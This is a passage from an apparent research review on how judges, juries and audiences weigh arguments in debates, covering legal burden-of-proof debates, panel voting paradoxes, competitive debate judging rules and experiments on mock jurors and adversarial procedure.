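
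Other scholars want juries to compare whole stories. In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, Allen and Stein argue that the jury should prefer the story that makes most sense, judged by its "coherence, consilience, causality, and evidential coverage" (consilience is roughly how wide a range of facts a story explains). In the version Ronald Allen developed with Michael Pardo, the jury picks the best explanation of all the evidence and then checks whether it includes every element. Schwartz and Sober answer that the claimant still has to pass two tests, one on the whole and one on the parts, so the problem returns unless passing the test on the parts is necessary but not sufficient. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* also finds the problem in both approaches, but does not treat it as a serious threat to the accuracy of either.

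Nance's reply seems the best of these for a judge who wants only the truth. Such a judge has no reason to accept a claim that is 36% likely just because its defender won every exchange about it.

### When a panel votes

A related problem appears when several judges decide together. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives the example of three judges in a contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it.

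| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three judges vote on each of the two issues, the claimant wins both votes, so the defendant is liable. If they vote on the outcome instead, the defendant wins two to one. This conflict, which arises even though every judge is consistent, is called the *doctrinal paradox*. A panel that votes by issue judges point by point as a group, even if each member considered the whole case.

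Mongin (2018) notes that the two methods coincide when there is only one judge. That holds if the judge answers each issue with yes or no, but a judge who is 60% sure of each issue faces the conjunction problem.

No other way of adding up the votes can fix the voting method. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a theorem showing that no procedure can always turn consistent individual judgments into consistent group judgments while meeting a few minimal conditions, such as treating all judges alike and all propositions alike. A court therefore has to give up either one of those conditions or the guarantee of consistency. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, propose that judges who face the paradox openly vote on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more.

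In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculates how likely the paradox is. If every consistent combination of views is equally likely, the probability is about 9% with three judges and approaches 25% as the panel grows.

List also considers which method finds the truth more often. Suppose there was both a contract and a breach, and each judge has an independent 60% chance of being right about either issue. On average, only 36% of judges would accept both, so a large panel voting on the outcome will almost certainly reject a true claim. The same panel will almost certainly accept the claim if it votes on each issue separately, because the majority will be right on each.

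With three judges, voting by issue has a smaller advantage. A panel that votes by issue accepts a true claim 42% of the time, compared with 30% for one that votes on the outcome. But if there was a contract and no breach, it wrongly finds the defendant liable 23% of the time, compared with 15%. Voting by issue always makes it easier for the claimant to win, so a small panel's choice should depend on whether it is worse to reject a true claim or to wrongly find a defendant liable.

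### A judge who hears only part of the evidence

So far the judges have heard every point, but most real debates are too short for that. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask what rules a judge should adopt when there is time for only two arguments.

Their model has five equally important aspects, each of which favours one side or the other. In one of their examples, an expert has written a report for each weekday on which of two television channels is better that day, and the judge wants to pick the channel that wins on most days. Both debaters know all five reports. Neither can lie, and each can only cite reports in their own favour. There are 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations of reports, so a debate rule can be scored by how many of them lead to the wrong verdict under it.

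Suppose only one debater speaks, and wins by citing any two favourable reports. The judge then makes 10 errors, one for each combination in which that debater has exactly two. A better rule requires both reports to come from the same group, either Monday to Wednesday or Thursday and Friday. A debater with at least three favourable reports always has two in the same group, so a debater who deserves to win never loses, and the number of errors falls to 4.

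Adding an opponent doesn't automatically help. If both debaters speak at the same time, citing one report each, even the best rule makes 5 errors. If the second debater replies to the first, the best rule makes only 3. With weekdays in place of Glazer and Rubinstein's numbered aspects, it looks like this:

| First debater cites | Second debater wins by citing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
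| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Each side has made one point of equal weight, so a tally would be tied. The rule works because the judge can also learn about the uncited reports from the choice of reply. Suppose the first debater cites Monday. If the second replies with Tuesday, there is an 80% chance that the second is right. If the second replies with Wednesday, the judge should suspect that the Tuesday report was unfavourable to the second debater, and there is a 75% chance that the first is right.

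Wednesday's report doesn't count as an answer to Monday's, or vice versa, so if each debater uses one of them, whoever speaks first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has some pair like this. The wrong side sometimes wins, even under the best rule. A first debater with Monday, Wednesday and Friday deserves to win but loses, because the opponent has a winning reply to each report.

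People seem to reason somewhat like this without any training. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 people whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better answer to Tuesday's, and about 69% chose Wednesday's. When 38 students were asked to counter bad news about education in Bangkok with evidence from another city, half chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. A judge may take an answer from far away as an admission that the nearby evidence is unfavourable. But this instinct is a poor guide to good rules. If the second speaker must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East, the judge makes 7 errors, more than under the best rule for a single speaker.

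Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate with no errors. The first debater names three days as favourable, and the second wins by showing that any one of them is not. A debater who really has three favourable days can list them safely, and anyone else has to include a false one. The judge needs to check only one report. This debate breaks the model's ban on unsupported claims, and it works because the first debater has staked the whole case on every item in the list, so a single refuted point should defeat it.

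### What competing advocates bring out

Other economists have studied what evidence reaches the judge. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers parties who can hide information but cannot fake it. A sophisticated judge who knows what a party could have shown will count silence against that party. If only A spoke in the ten-point debate, such a judge would notice that A had shown only eight points and infer that the other two favoured B. To reach the right verdict, the judge would also have to know how strong those two were likely to be.

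A naive judge draws no conclusions from what a party leaves out, so needs an opponent to supply the missing points. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough for such a judge, but can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of the argument, all the information is disclosed if, in every possible situation, some party wants the truth known. When A and B both speak, even a naive judge hears all ten points.

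Finding evidence also takes effort, a problem Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) address in *Advocates*. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain the idea in *Sequential Advocacy*. Suppose a minister hires one investigator to look for arguments for and against a new road. Outsiders can verify the decision but not the quality of the evidence, so the minister can tie the investigator's pay only to the decision. An argument for the road and an argument against it cancel out, and the decision is the same as if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator who has found one therefore has little reason to look for the other. If the minister instead hires two advocates and pays each when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search.

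Beniers and colleagues add that if one advocate finds something early, the other may give up, because the best result still available is to restore the status quo. The minister then has to pay for that result too. Having the advocates search one after the other is cheaper, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

These models support having two sides, but they offer little guidance on how to judge them. They assume the judge understands each piece of evidence once it arrives. The judge who counted exchanges in the ten-point debate had heard everything and still chose the wrong side.

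### The best case for each way of judging

Judging the overall case is a better defence against a debater who raises many weak points. A debater can raise weak arguments faster than an opponent can answer them, and a tally counts each unanswered one as a win. Weighting each point by its strength and multiplying the weights doesn't solve this either, because small errors compound. Suppose a debater raises twenty worthless points, and the judge treats each as favouring that side by 1.2 to 1 when the true ratio is 1 to 1. Multiplied together, they favour that side by about 38 to 1. A judge who considers the overall case can ask what the world should look like if the claim were true, and notice that none of the twenty points is the evidence one would most expect to find.

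A judge who looks only at the overall case can be misled by a vague story that survives every refutation. Suppose a debater repairs an account four times, each time with a new assumption: the witness was confused, the log was faulty, someone lost the letter, the expert had a grudge. If each assumption has an independent 1 in 3 chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 1 in 81. The finished story may still fit all the evidence, and a judge who compares only finished stories will not count the repairs against it. Line-by-line judging keeps a record of the repairs. It also exposes a story so loose that it would have fitted the opposite evidence equally well. The evidence then has a Bayes factor close to 1, so the good fit gives almost no support to the story.

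A judge can use both the overall case and the point-by-point exchanges, but for different purposes. Schwartz and Sober regard the instruction to check each element as a test of whether the story the jury believes amounts to the legal claim. The judge of a debate could likewise weigh the whole case first, then check whether any point it needs in order to be true has failed. Each of the other exchanges would change the odds only as much as its evidence justifies. Debaters can make this easier by naming in advance the points on which their case depends, as in the debate over three listed days. Someone with a vague story will be reluctant to name any, and a judge can reasonably hold that against them.

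## Competitive and public debates: judging rules and records of who wins

Competitive debate has written rules both for judging the overall case and for judging line by line. Line-by-line judging is most explicit in American policy debate, in which an affirmative team of two students proposes a plan for the federal government and a negative team of two attacks it. Each round has four longer speeches, in which the teams build their cases, followed by four shorter rebuttals.

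### The flow and the dropped argument

A judge's notes on the round, called the flow, form a grid. Each main argument gets its own sheet and each speech its own column, so a reply sits next to the claim it answers. An empty space beside a claim means nobody answered it, and debaters call that argument *dropped*. By convention, a dropped argument counts as conceded. The *General Debate Judge Guide* asks tournament judges to treat it as "valid even if you personally disagree with it".

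Smelko and Smelko (2013) write in *Debate 101*, a textbook for high school debaters, that as a rule of thumb the affirmative will or should lose 90% of the time if its second speaker misses a complete and well-evidenced negative argument.

The convention rewards a team for making more arguments than its opponents have time to answer. In the middle of the round, the negative gives two speeches in a row, totaling 13 minutes, and then one affirmative speaker has five minutes to reply. To answer everything at the same length, that speaker would have to talk 2.6 times as fast. At the biggest tournaments, both sides talk extremely fast, which is called "spreading". Smelko and Smelko advise debaters to ask for the text of their opponents' speeches, because the spoken words can be almost impossible to follow.

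They also describe how a dropped argument can decide a round. The negative argues that the plan will cost the president political support, so a trade agreement with South Korea will fail, and that without the agreement there will be a nuclear war in Korea. The affirmative replies that the plan will gain the president support, so the agreement will pass. The negative then drops the argument. But its claim that the agreement prevents a war is still on the flow, and so is the affirmative's unanswered claim that the plan gets the agreement passed. The affirmative takes credit for preventing a nuclear war and probably wins.

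Suppose that the war would kill a million people, and that the negative has also shown that the plan would kill 10,000 people in some other way. A judge who treats the conceded claims as true has to vote for the plan. But the plan prevents the war only if it rescues the agreement, the agreement stops an attack, and the attack would otherwise have turned nuclear. If each step is 10% likely given the ones before it, the plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million people, or 1,000 lives saved on average. A judge who used these figures would vote against the plan.

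There is still a good reason for the convention, because a judge who supplies the missing answer makes the result depend on what that judge happens to know or believe. NFHS's *Judging Policy Debate*, a set of training slides from the American high school federation, advises judges not to "debate the debaters".

An opponent's silence is also evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose, using invented percentages, that debaters with enough time leave half of all sound arguments unanswered, because they have no good reply, but only 5% of unsound ones. Silence then has a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of the argument being sound. Debaters who have to answer 13 minutes of material in five might skip 60% of the sound arguments and 40% of the unsound ones, which reduces the factor to 1.5. Fast delivery should generally make dropped arguments more common and less informative, yet by convention they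 still count as conceded.

Not every judge applies the convention strictly. One contributor to *Judge Philosophies*, a page where judges tell debaters what to expect, considers the line-by-line arguments important but may reject a barely developed one "even if it is dropped".

The final speeches also bring judges back to an overall view of the round. Smelko and Smelko advise the last negative speaker to pick one or two arguments and explain why they matter more than everything else, which makes that speaker "part line-by-line debater and part salesperson". In the National Debate Tournament's *2016 Final Round Ballots*, one judge of the college championship praised Harvard for explaining "how I should assess and think through different questions". In the tournament's *2023 Final Round Ballots*, a judge thought it might be too much to ask the affirmative to answer every one of the negative's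 examples, but was troubled that it had not directly answered any of the arguments about one of them.

### Rules that ask for a view of the whole

NFHS tells judges to choose a standard, apply it consistently and let the debaters know what it is. It lists three.

A *stock issues* judge asks a fixed set of questions. Is there a serious problem? Is current policy unable to solve it? Would the plan solve it? Does the plan fall within the resolution? Would it do more good than harm? The affirmative's case is then a chain of claims like those in the previous section, and the negative can win by refuting one claim.

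A *policymaker* treats the round as a choice between the plan and the alternative, and votes for whichever would leave the world better off. A lost exchange matters only as far as it changes the harms and benefits. This is the closest of the three to overall-case judging, although the sample answers NFHS offers judges add an exception that a plan outside the resolution loses, whatever its benefits. A *tabula rasa* ("blank slate") judge lets the debaters argue about which standard to use.

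The World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) goes further towards judging the overall case. It uses the British Parliamentary format, in which two teams argue each side and a panel ranks all four. The WUDC *Debating and Judging Manual* tells judges to decide as an "ordinary intelligent voter", who follows the news, has no specialist knowledge and has not already taken a side on the motion. Their assessments should be "always holistic and comparative". No team automatically wins or loses for a single thing it did, and the number of arguments it made does not matter in itself. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and updated it again for the 2026 championship, so the current wording may differ. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) gives its judges guidance in nearly the same words.

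"Holistic" has a narrower meaning in WUDC judging than in overall-case judging. Judges consider everything the teams said, but may not use their own expert knowledge to reject a false claim. An unanswered argument keeps whatever force it had, unless it was seriously implausible to begin with. Judges also distinguish between a team that ignored an argument and one that never had a chance to answer it. In the second case, they estimate how well the argument would have stood up to a reply, but only as a last resort. This partly corrects for the problem that the lack of a reply can be very weak evidence that an argument is sound.

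Judges who weigh the whole debate must decide how much each issue counts. One WSDC document discusses a close debate in which each team has won a different issue and neither has explained which issue matters more. According to WSDC training slides, judges should rank issues first by how much time the teams spent on each, then by what the teams agreed was important, then by the reasons they gave. Judges should use their own ranking only if the teams offered none.

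Letting the debaters decide how much each point counts is fair to them, but it can produce the wrong answer. In the ten-point debate of the previous section, B was probably right because of two strong points. If both teams had spent most of their time on A's eight weak points, a judge following the slides might well have ranked those above B's two.

### Do judges agree with each other?

Barnes, in *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges*, tested whether expert judges decide as ordinary intelligent people would, using 20 British Parliamentary debates from a 2014 tournament for 16 of the world's best teams. Expert panels judged as usual. Barnes also recruited 40 staff, faculty and students who knew nothing about competitive debating, briefed them for half an hour and had them judge the same debates in panels of three. Every judge wrote down a ranking before the panel's discussion.

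A ranking of four teams involves six comparisons between pairs of teams. Before they talked, two experts on the same panel disagreed on about two of the six on average, so they agreed on which team had done better about two-thirds of the time. Random rankings would agree half the time. No expert panel began in complete agreement. Two lay judges disagreed on about 2.2 comparisons on average, which was not a statistically significant difference from the experts.

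Discussion seems to have removed some of the noise. In 44% of cases, the expert and lay panels in a room gave rankings after discussion that were identical or differed on one comparison. In the five debates that two lay panels watched, their final rankings differed on only 0.8 comparisons on average. Small differences still added up over the tournament. If the lay panels had decided the results, only two of the four finalists would have been the same.

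Both groups of judges tended to favour the closing opposition team, which gives the last speech, over the opening government team, which gives the first, and the lay judges did so more strongly. Barnes found the same pattern in seven years of results from the tournament and in the 2014 world championship. Since the lay judges had no debating experience, the pattern probably comes from the positions and not from habits that judges pick up on the circuit. The last team has heard everyone else, and nobody can reply to its final speech. Going last does not help in every format. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

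The motion can favour one side as well, but a single tournament has too few debates to tell whether it did. Australs' *Motion Statistics* (2015) records 14 wins for the negative and 8 for the affirmative in Australasian championship debates on whether people in very corrupt states should evade tax. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time. The choice of judges may matter too. Falkenstien found that in early knockout rounds, a team was more likely to advance if one of the judges came from its home region.

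Even complete agreement between judges wouldn't show that they were right. A motion like "This House would invade Syria", one of WUDC's examples, has no established correct answer, and debaters don't choose their sides. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed debaters at competitions and found that their beliefs beforehand were on average no closer to their assigned side than to the other. Tournament results are therefore evidence about what persuades judges and how consistently it does so.

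### What sways an audience

Public debates let researchers study audiences who judge without formal rules. In Intelligence Squared, an American series, teams of experts argue for or against a motion in front of a live audience, which votes before and after the debate. The winner is the side whose share of the vote rises more. This only partly corrects for the audience's initial leanings, because a side that starts with 80% of the vote can gain at most 20 percentage points.

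Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analysed 108 of these debates to find out whether winners press their own talking points or take up their opponents'. They defined each side's talking points as the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from the other side's, then measured how often each side used both sets of words in the discussion. Both winners and losers used their own talking points less in the discussion than in their opening statements. The winners cut back slightly more, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08).

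Zhang and colleagues' clearer result is that winners took up more of the new points their opponents raised during the discussion than losers did (p < 0.01), usually to attack them. They identified these points by looking for new words that one side introduced and the other then used at least twice, and found about ten per debate. In a debate about the prospects of millennials, for example, one side called them "digital natives". The other side, which won, replied that people from the previous generation had founded the companies that made them so.

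Counting words is a crude way to follow an argument. When annotators checked 50 of these points, they found that opponents were challenging the point in 26 cases and supporting it in 7. Another 13 were not valid discussion points, often because the two sides had used the same word for different ideas. Still, a model using these measures correctly predicted the winner in up to 65% of the debates that did not end in a tie, compared with 60% for one that used the audience's laughter and applause. Audiences seem to reward a side for engaging in the exchanges, but better debaters, or those with a stronger case, may also find it easier to engage.

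*Winning on the Merits* (2017) examined the topics debaters chose in 118 debates from the same series. Its statistical model estimated how strong each topic was for each side. Topics that were strong for the side using them made up 59.5% of the winners' topics and 54.5% of the losers'. The gap was wider, 44.4% to 30.1%, when people who didn't know the results rated the topics. Winners also tended to steer the discussion towards topics that were strong for them and weak for their opponents. So the audience's verdict depended partly on which topics got the most attention, as well as on who had the better reply. "Strong" here means persuasive, whether or not the topic supports the truth.

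The largest records come from the internet. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". The person defending the opinion also decides who has succeeded, so there is no neutral judge.

Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 20,000 of these discussions for *Winning Arguments*. In those with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth, and early replies did better even among people new to the forum. Some back-and-forth with the original poster was associated with success, but a long exchange was not. In 129 cases where a challenger replied six or more times, none earned a delta. Persistence may put posters off, or exchanges may run long because the poster is not going to be persuaded.

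Tan and colleagues also compared similar replies to the same post, one of which had succeeded. The best single predictor of success was using different words from the original post. Successful replies were also more likely to link to evidence and less likely to use very intense language. At Intelligence Squared, by contrast, winners took up their opponents' words. The difference may be that an audience watching a contest wants to see attacks answered, while someone who has already thought through their own reasons is more likely to change their mind on hearing a new one. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features causes people to change their minds.

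*Change My View?* (2026) separates three kinds of delta: those where posters fully reverse their view, those where they modify it, and those where they only concede some good points. A delta can therefore be closer to winning one exchange than to winning on the main question.

People's existing beliefs also affect whom they find convincing. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) credits work by Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie with showing how much an audience's characteristics and beliefs matter. It also cites evidence that a debater's skill, estimated from earlier debates, helps predict who convinces the audience. If an argument wins over people who were already inclined to agree, its success is weak evidence of its quality. The same concern applies to debates between AI systems, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares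 judges with different prior beliefs about COVID-19. WUDC's ordinary intelligent voter starts with no opinion on the motion but, according to its judging manual, is unlike most real people, and perhaps unlike any.

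## Experiments on jurors and other lay judges

Unlike tournament ballots and audience votes, experiments on mock jurors can show what causes a verdict, because separate groups judge versions of the same case that differ in one feature. The mock jurors are usually students or members of the public with no training in law or debating.

### Jurors build a story

The best-known account of how jurors decide is the *story model* of the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), they explain that jurors first arrange the evidence into a story about what happened, filling the gaps with what they know about how people behave. The judge then tells the jurors the possible verdicts and what each one requires, and they pick the verdict that best matches their story. In a self-defence case, for example, a juror might have to decide whether a man who was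 "pinned against a wall" in the story counts as "unable to escape" in law.

Jurors who can think of several stories should accept the most coherent one, meaning the most complete, consistent and plausible. Pennington and Hastie argue that trials encourage this method because witnesses give their evidence out of sequence and leave gaps, and because the meaning of one statement depends on others. For example, a man who went home to fetch a knife may have been planning a murder or afraid of one.

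In early interviews, Pennington and Hastie found that jurors who disagreed about the verdict had built different stories from the same evidence, but understood the legal categories in much the same way. In a memory test, jurors tended to say they recognised sentences that fitted their own story, including some they had never heard. Neither result shows that stories cause verdicts, because a juror could choose a verdict first and then build a story to justify it.

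Pennington and Hastie varied how easy it was to build each side's story. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defence evidence. Each side's sentences followed either the order in which the events happened (story order) or the order in which witnesses described them at the trial (witness order). The students then chose between murder and self-defence. The table gives the percentage who chose murder.

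| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78% across the four conditions, even though everyone heard the same 100 sentences. A judge who scored each sentence separately and added up the scores would have reached the same verdict in every condition. Each percentage is rough because there were only about 30 students per condition, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Pennington and Hastie found the effect again in later experiments. Students remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, so story order did more than help them remember it.

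The students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident, which Pennington and Hastie had not predicted. This result fits the model less well, because two good stories ought to leave a juror less certain than one.

It is less clear whether a side gains by speaking first or last. Thibaut and Walker claimed that jurors are most influenced by what they hear last. D. C. Pennington (1982), a different Pennington, tested this in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* with a more realistic trial structure and found that what came first had more influence.

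### The verdict changes the evidence

A judge who scores points separately needs an opinion about each point that does not depend on who is winning. Holyoak and Simon (1999) tested whether people have such opinions in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*. They gave 54 students an invented lawsuit in which an investor, Smith, had posted a pessimistic message about a software company, Quest, on an online bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued Smith for libel. The sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether it had caused the collapse and whether Smith had acted out of spite. They also disagreed about whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

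Before hearing about the lawsuit, the students rated the same six issues in short, unconnected scenarios about other people and companies. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the issues again. Holyoak and Simon put the ratings on a scale from −5 (fully for Smith) to 5 (fully for Quest). Their main analysis excludes six students who switched sides late. Of the other 48, 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith.

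At the start, the students who would later find for Quest averaged 0.37 and the others −0.20, a difference that could be due to chance. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, and opinions on all six points had moved towards the verdict each group chose. The students' views had also become more connected. Of the 21 possible correlations among the six points and the verdict, only 2 were significantly positive at the start, but 20 were at the end.

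The students could have picked a winner and then adjusted their opinions to match. To check this, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of them to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding. While they waited, they said which way they were leaning and rated the six points. Their opinions had already shifted as far as they would. They may still have been justifying the leaning they had just stated, but that leaning was not a firm decision, since six of the 30 later abandoned it.

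Holyoak and Simon also ran an experiment in which they changed the information about a single point. Simon and colleagues (2004) report that the change led to more verdicts for the side it favoured and also shifted opinions on all the other points, including unrelated ones. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the experimenters chose which point to change.

Psychologists call this pattern *coherence-based reasoning*. People reason from the evidence to a verdict and from the emerging verdict back to the evidence. Some of this is sensible, since bad management becomes a more likely cause of the bankruptcy if Smith's gloomy message was well founded. But whether the internet resembles a newspaper has no bearing on whether Smith was spiteful.

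A judge who works line by line can therefore count the same initial preference many times, because they read every unclear point in favour of the side they think is ahead. These small errors multiply, as they did with the twenty worthless points in the earlier example. If the evidence on all six points is balanced, but a judge who slightly prefers Quest reads each as favouring Quest by 1.5 to 1, the combined odds are about 11 to 1, or 92% confidence. Holyoak and Simon's students split almost evenly over the verdict, yet 75% of them rated their confidence at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale.

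Weighting each point carefully does not solve this problem, because the weights shift too. A score sheet that a judge fills in after deciding will probably show the winner ahead on most points, whatever led to the decision. The same may be true of the long written decisions in the COVID-19 debate.

Judges may not notice that their views have changed. Holyoak and Simon asked 18 students to recall the ratings they had given two weeks earlier, before reading the case. Those who had since found for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, but their actual average was −0.30. Those who had found for Quest remembered theirs almost exactly. With so few students, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

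People start to favour one side long before the end, so debate judges may not avoid the problem by taking notes as they listen. Newswise describes two experiments in which Carlson and Russo tracked which verdict people favoured as the evidence came in. Among student participants, 75% distorted new evidence to support whichever verdict they favoured at the time. Of 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse, 85% did so, and their distortion was about twice as large. It also grew as they became more confident. Experiments on students may therefore understate the effect in real juries.

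Coherence shifts have held up well. Holyoak and Simon found them again when a week separated the first ratings from the case. Simon and other colleagues report in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* that the pattern stayed the same when they changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, and appeared in people with different attitudes. Participants who changed their minds about the verdict also changed their view of the facts. Simon and colleagues (2008) list similar findings from other kinds of reasoning, such as drawing analogies and applying rules to ambiguous situations. Much of this work comes from one group of researchers, so Carlson and Russo's results are a useful separate check.

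### More arguments or better ones?

A judge who counts arguments should find nine more convincing than three. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggest in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength if strong messages usually contain longer and more detailed arguments. They cite a 1984 study by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which people who seemed to rely on such shortcuts agreed more with a message of nine arguments than with one of three.

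*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) sums up earlier findings on *involvement*, which is how much an issue matters to a person. With low involvement, more arguments are more persuasive, but with high involvement the effect depends on how good the arguments are. The study again compared nine arguments with three, and gave some students a stake in the issue by letting them vote on their final exam questions. It found no significant main effect of either number or involvement. The arguments were of middling quality, which might explain why number made no difference to the involved students, but based on the earlier findings, nine arguments should still have persuaded the others more than three.

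Careful judges can also respond to the number of arguments. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and were unaffected by whether the person arguing was likeable. Responding to the number of arguments need not be a mistake, since six independent arguments are better evidence than two of the same strength.

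Many of these studies use "strong" in a special sense. As *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out, Petty and Cacioppo called a message strong if people who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts. The research can therefore show that attentive people respond more to arguments that people find convincing on reflection, but not that they are better at recognising true conclusions, as a debate judge must.

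Some psychologists think people average the strength of arguments instead of adding it up. Suppose a debater has one argument worth 10 to 1 and adds an independent one worth 1.2 to 1. Multiplying gives 12 to 1, so the second argument helps a little. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale gives about 3.5 to 1, so the debater would do better to leave the second one out. The textbook advice to finish on one or two arguments would work well on a judge who averages.

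A judge who averages the strength of each side's points is hard to overwhelm with weak ones, but will also undervalue a large number of fairly good ones. If A has eight independent points worth 3 to 1 each, and B has two worth 10 to 1 each, the correct odds are about 66 to 1 for A, but a judge who compares averages would choose B.

The main evidence for averaging is the *dilution effect*, in which useless information weakens the influence of useful information (Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, 1981). For instance, someone who hears that a student studies 40 hours a week might predict excellent grades, then predict slightly lower ones on learning that the student has two brothers. The second fact has a Bayes factor of 1, so it should not change the prediction.

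The dilution effect is less secure than the coherence shifts. After publicly registering their study plan, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) asked 796 people to predict students' grades, with or without useless information. They did not replicate the effect, as they report in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*. Peters and Rothbart had already argued, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, that the outcome depends on the particular useless facts. If having two brothers makes a student seem less like a typical hard worker, the prediction becomes more moderate. A fact that makes the student seem more typical can make the prediction more extreme.

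Other explanations don't involve averaging either. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes the effect partly to people's assumption, normal in conversation, that whatever they are told is relevant. An opponent in a debate can at least challenge that assumption. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* used simple visual evidence and traced the effect to the inferences people draw, not to a faulty way of combining evidence. Experiments that mix weak arguments with strong ones have produced conflicting results, so neither counting nor averaging reliably describes how lay judges combine arguments.

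### Do opposing advocates help find the truth?

All these experiments hold the evidence fixed, but in a real trial the evidence depends on who collects it. In an *adversarial* system, such as the American one, each side finds and presents its own evidence, and the judge or jury mostly listens. In an *inquisitorial* system, common in continental Europe, the judge leads the questioning. Judged debate is adversarial, so experiments that compare the two systems test its basic idea.

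John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind published an early comparison of adversarial and single-reader presentation in 1972. Student judges heard 50 statements about a tavern brawl, half of them favourable to the defendant, and decided whether he had acted in self-defence. In the adversarial version, one student read the prosecution's 25 statements and another read the defence's. In the other version, one person read all 50. The researchers had led half the judges to expect that the defendant was guilty. These judges found him guilty less often in the adversarial version than in the single-reader version. For the other judges, the format made no significant difference.

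The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška objected that this did not test truth-finding. The judges did not have to work out which statements were true, and the case had no correct answer. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, he writes that the students who followed their bias may have been right.

The same three researchers then studied the lawyers in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973). They had 104 law students buy facts about a stabbing, each costing more than the last, and choose which to pass on to the court. Half the students were supposed to win for a client, and half to help the judge reach a fair decision. The researchers controlled what share of the facts helped each side.

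The partisan lawyers searched harder than the neutral lawyers only when the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts were favourable, they bought about 26 facts on average, and the neutral lawyers bought 20. The partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. As a result, when the facts split 25–75, two opposing partisans gave the court a split of about 36–64, while two neutral lawyers passed on almost the original split. The partisans did not give the court more facts in total than the neutral lawyers did.

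This would matter a great deal to a judge who counts facts. Each pair of partisans gave the court about 18 different facts. If each fact were independent and favored its side by 1.5 to 1, a 25–75 split would mean odds of nearly 40 to 1 for the stronger side, and a 36–64 split only about 8 to 1. Lind and colleagues note that the extra searching can correct for an unlucky first batch of evidence. But if the first batch was representative, the same searching makes a weak case look better than it is. A judge who knows that the losing side searches harder could allow for this, but would have to guess by how much.

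Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in disputes where one party deserved to lose and a hidden fact would show it. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the evidence while a referee listened passively. In the inquisitorial version, the referee asked the questions. When only the party in the wrong knew the hidden fact, inquisitorial referees discovered it more often and decided more accurately. When the other party had a clue to it, and so some idea of what to look for, the adversarial version did better.

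In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) analysed the cases in which the hidden fact never came out. Inquisitorial referees were again more accurate, and adversarial referees were more inclined to split the disputed sum equally. Wilf accused the COVID-19 judges of a similar habit.

Other work suggests that the answer depends on the circumstances. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court as one that compares each side's most favourable evidence and an inquisitorial court as one that averages all the evidence, and neither is always better. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competition between two expert witnesses led them to tell the truth and improved jurors' decisions. However, *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role skews lawyers' own views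 of the evidence, so advocates can mislead a court while believing their own case.

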